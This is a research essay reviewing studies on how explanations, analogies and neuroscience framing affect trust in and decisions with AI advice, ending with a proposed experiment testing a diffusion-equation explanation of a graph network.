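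There is better evidence about the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychology. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,624 ratings from 430 people. A superfluous sentence about the brain raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. The paper also cites an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. But the effect depends on the example. The paper's classroom experiment tested a single finding on 887 students over several years, and the sentence about the brain lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

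*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that longer explanations were also more satisfying, whether or not they contained neuroscience. People without mathematical training may therefore praise a page of equations about a network because of its length or look. The equations may still be correct, but such praise is weak evidence that the readers have understood them.

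### Analogies in decisions with AI

Satisfaction with an explanation does more harm when people act on it. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 participants and a system that made bail decisions using prohibited information such as race or gender. People were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when it gave a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same. In a study of more than 1,500 people reported in *A Comprehensive Perspective*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) concludes that research has found no consistent evidence that explanations improve decisions made with AI.

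He, Balayn and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology studied whether everyday analogies work better. In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, 100 online workers wrote 600 analogies to explain an AI's judgements. One example likens recognising prostate cancer by certain glands to recognising a unicorn by its horn. Experts found an analogy more helpful when they also rated it highly for qualities such as simplicity and similarity of relations. But nobody used the analogies to make a decision, and about a third of them were factually wrong.

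The group then tested how selected analogies affected people's decisions in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 280 people, mostly laypeople, judged whether 14 skin lesions were malignant. They first judged alone, then saw an AI's advice, which was right in ten cases, and could change their minds. Some participants also saw which medical signs the AI had used. Others read a plainer sentence, for instance that a certain kind of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy. Another group read the same sentence followed by an analogy, such as "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird."

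| Explanation | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy after initial disagreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 50% |
| Medical signs | 64% | 49% |
| Plainer sentence | 65% | 65% |
| Plainer sentence and analogy | 62% | 51% |
| Plainer sentence, analogy on request | 63% | 55% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all of them did worse than the AI, which was 71 per cent accurate. When people had first disagreed with the AI, the plainer sentence helped, but adding the analogy removed the benefit. The sentence helped mainly by persuading people to accept correct advice, but it may also have made them too willing to accept wrong advice. The analogies also did not help people learn which signs indicate cancer. People who found the analogies more helpful trusted the AI more, but they did not use its advice significantly differently.

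An earlier experiment used analogies to convey how reliable an AI is. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people predicted whether loan applications would succeed, with advice from a system that was right in seven of ten cases. One group saw only the advice, and a second was also told that the system was 75 per cent accurate. For a third group, the researchers compared this figure to the punctuality of French trains, the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts or the effectiveness of a vaccine. The first group was right 54 per cent of the time, the second 55 per cent and the third 48 per cent.

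Participants who knew more about the trains, forecasts or vaccines found the analogies more useful and felt they understood the system better, but didn't use its advice any better. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suggest that the analogies drew attention to the system's mistakes, which led people to rely on their own judgement. In a pilot, however, people working alone had been right only 43 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies and made about equally good decisions with each. Because everyone saw analogies, the follow-up cannot confirm that they do harm.

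Many studies test explanations with a substitute for a real decision, such as asking people to guess what the AI will answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared such a task with actual decisions and found that people's ratings of the systems did not predict how well they made decisions using them. Someone who can predict a network's output from a diffusion equation may still be unable to tell when that output is wrong.

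### When an analogy teaches something

The Delft analogies conveyed very little. Readers learn from the beak that a sign is strong, and from the train timetable that a system is right three times out of four. Most people can understand both points without an analogy, and about a quarter of those who disliked the loan analogies said that the percentage was enough. A comparison with diffusion conveys more because it has the kind of connected relations that Gentner describes, in this case between neighbours, differences and time.

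Gentner and Forbus (2025) give a legal example that compares discarding key parts of the US Voting Rights Act to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet. Adults easily see that in both cases the protection is why the harm has stopped. The speaker supplies both halves of this comparison, but people are much worse at finding a connection themselves. In a classic 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, but most used the story only when told that it might help.

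Comparing examples can make their shared structure easier to use. In 1999, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner gave management students two negotiation cases based on the same principle. Those who compared the cases were more likely to apply the principle in a later negotiation than those who studied each case separately.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju review research on medical risks, where the results are less consistent. Comparisons with familiar things, such as a flu vaccine or a car alarm, helped people who were good with numbers solve difficult problems and people who were less good with numbers solve easy ones. In another study, comparisons with drawing a red ball from a jar made risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 both seem smaller, but didn't help people tell them apart.

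These results suggest that an explanation of a network that diffuses information should include the full comparison. A node's value corresponds to temperature, an edge to contact between two pieces of metal, and a layer to a step in time. The explanation should also cover where the comparison fails, which a physicist might need most, while a doctor might have more need of the correspondences.

### How to test a diffusion equation on its readers

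None of these user studies tested a PDE as an explanation of a neural network. Succi, Guo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues base their claims about interpretability on the mathematics, which can't show whether the explanations help readers understand.

A direct test could use a small graph network that sorts scientific papers by topic and takes one explicit diffusion step per layer, so that the equation is true of it by construction. Researchers would recruit physicists and doctors, and assign the members of each profession at random to five groups:

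1. No explanation.
2. A plain sentence, such as "In each layer, every paper becomes a little more like the papers it is linked to."
3. The diffusion equation.
4. The comparison with heat, with a list of what corresponds to what and where the comparison fails.
5. An equation that looks similar but doesn't describe the network.

The last four explanations should be about equally long. Participants would then predict which labels change when someone deletes a citation, pick out labels that are probably wrong, and choose a repair, such as removing a layer or a link. Some questions should have different answers for heat and for the network. For example, if paper A is linked to B and B to C, how many layers does it take for a change in A to reach C? The answer is two, but a physicist who relies on the heat equation may expect an immediate effect. Participants would rate the explanation only after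 finishing these tasks.

If readers rated the false equation as highly as the true one but made worse predictions with it, the ratings would be measuring the equation's appeal. Comparing the equation with the plain sentence is just as important, because in the skin study the plainer sentence did better than the version with an analogy. If the equation improved predictions no more than the sentence did, these readers would not need the physics.

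Researchers would need about 1,750 people, or 175 in each of five groups in each of two professions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. With 50 people per group, they could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

Participants should also get questions that the equation can't answer, such as which word in a paper led to its label, with "can't tell" as an option. If people who had read the equation chose a word more often than those who hadn't, the equation would have given them unwarranted confidence.
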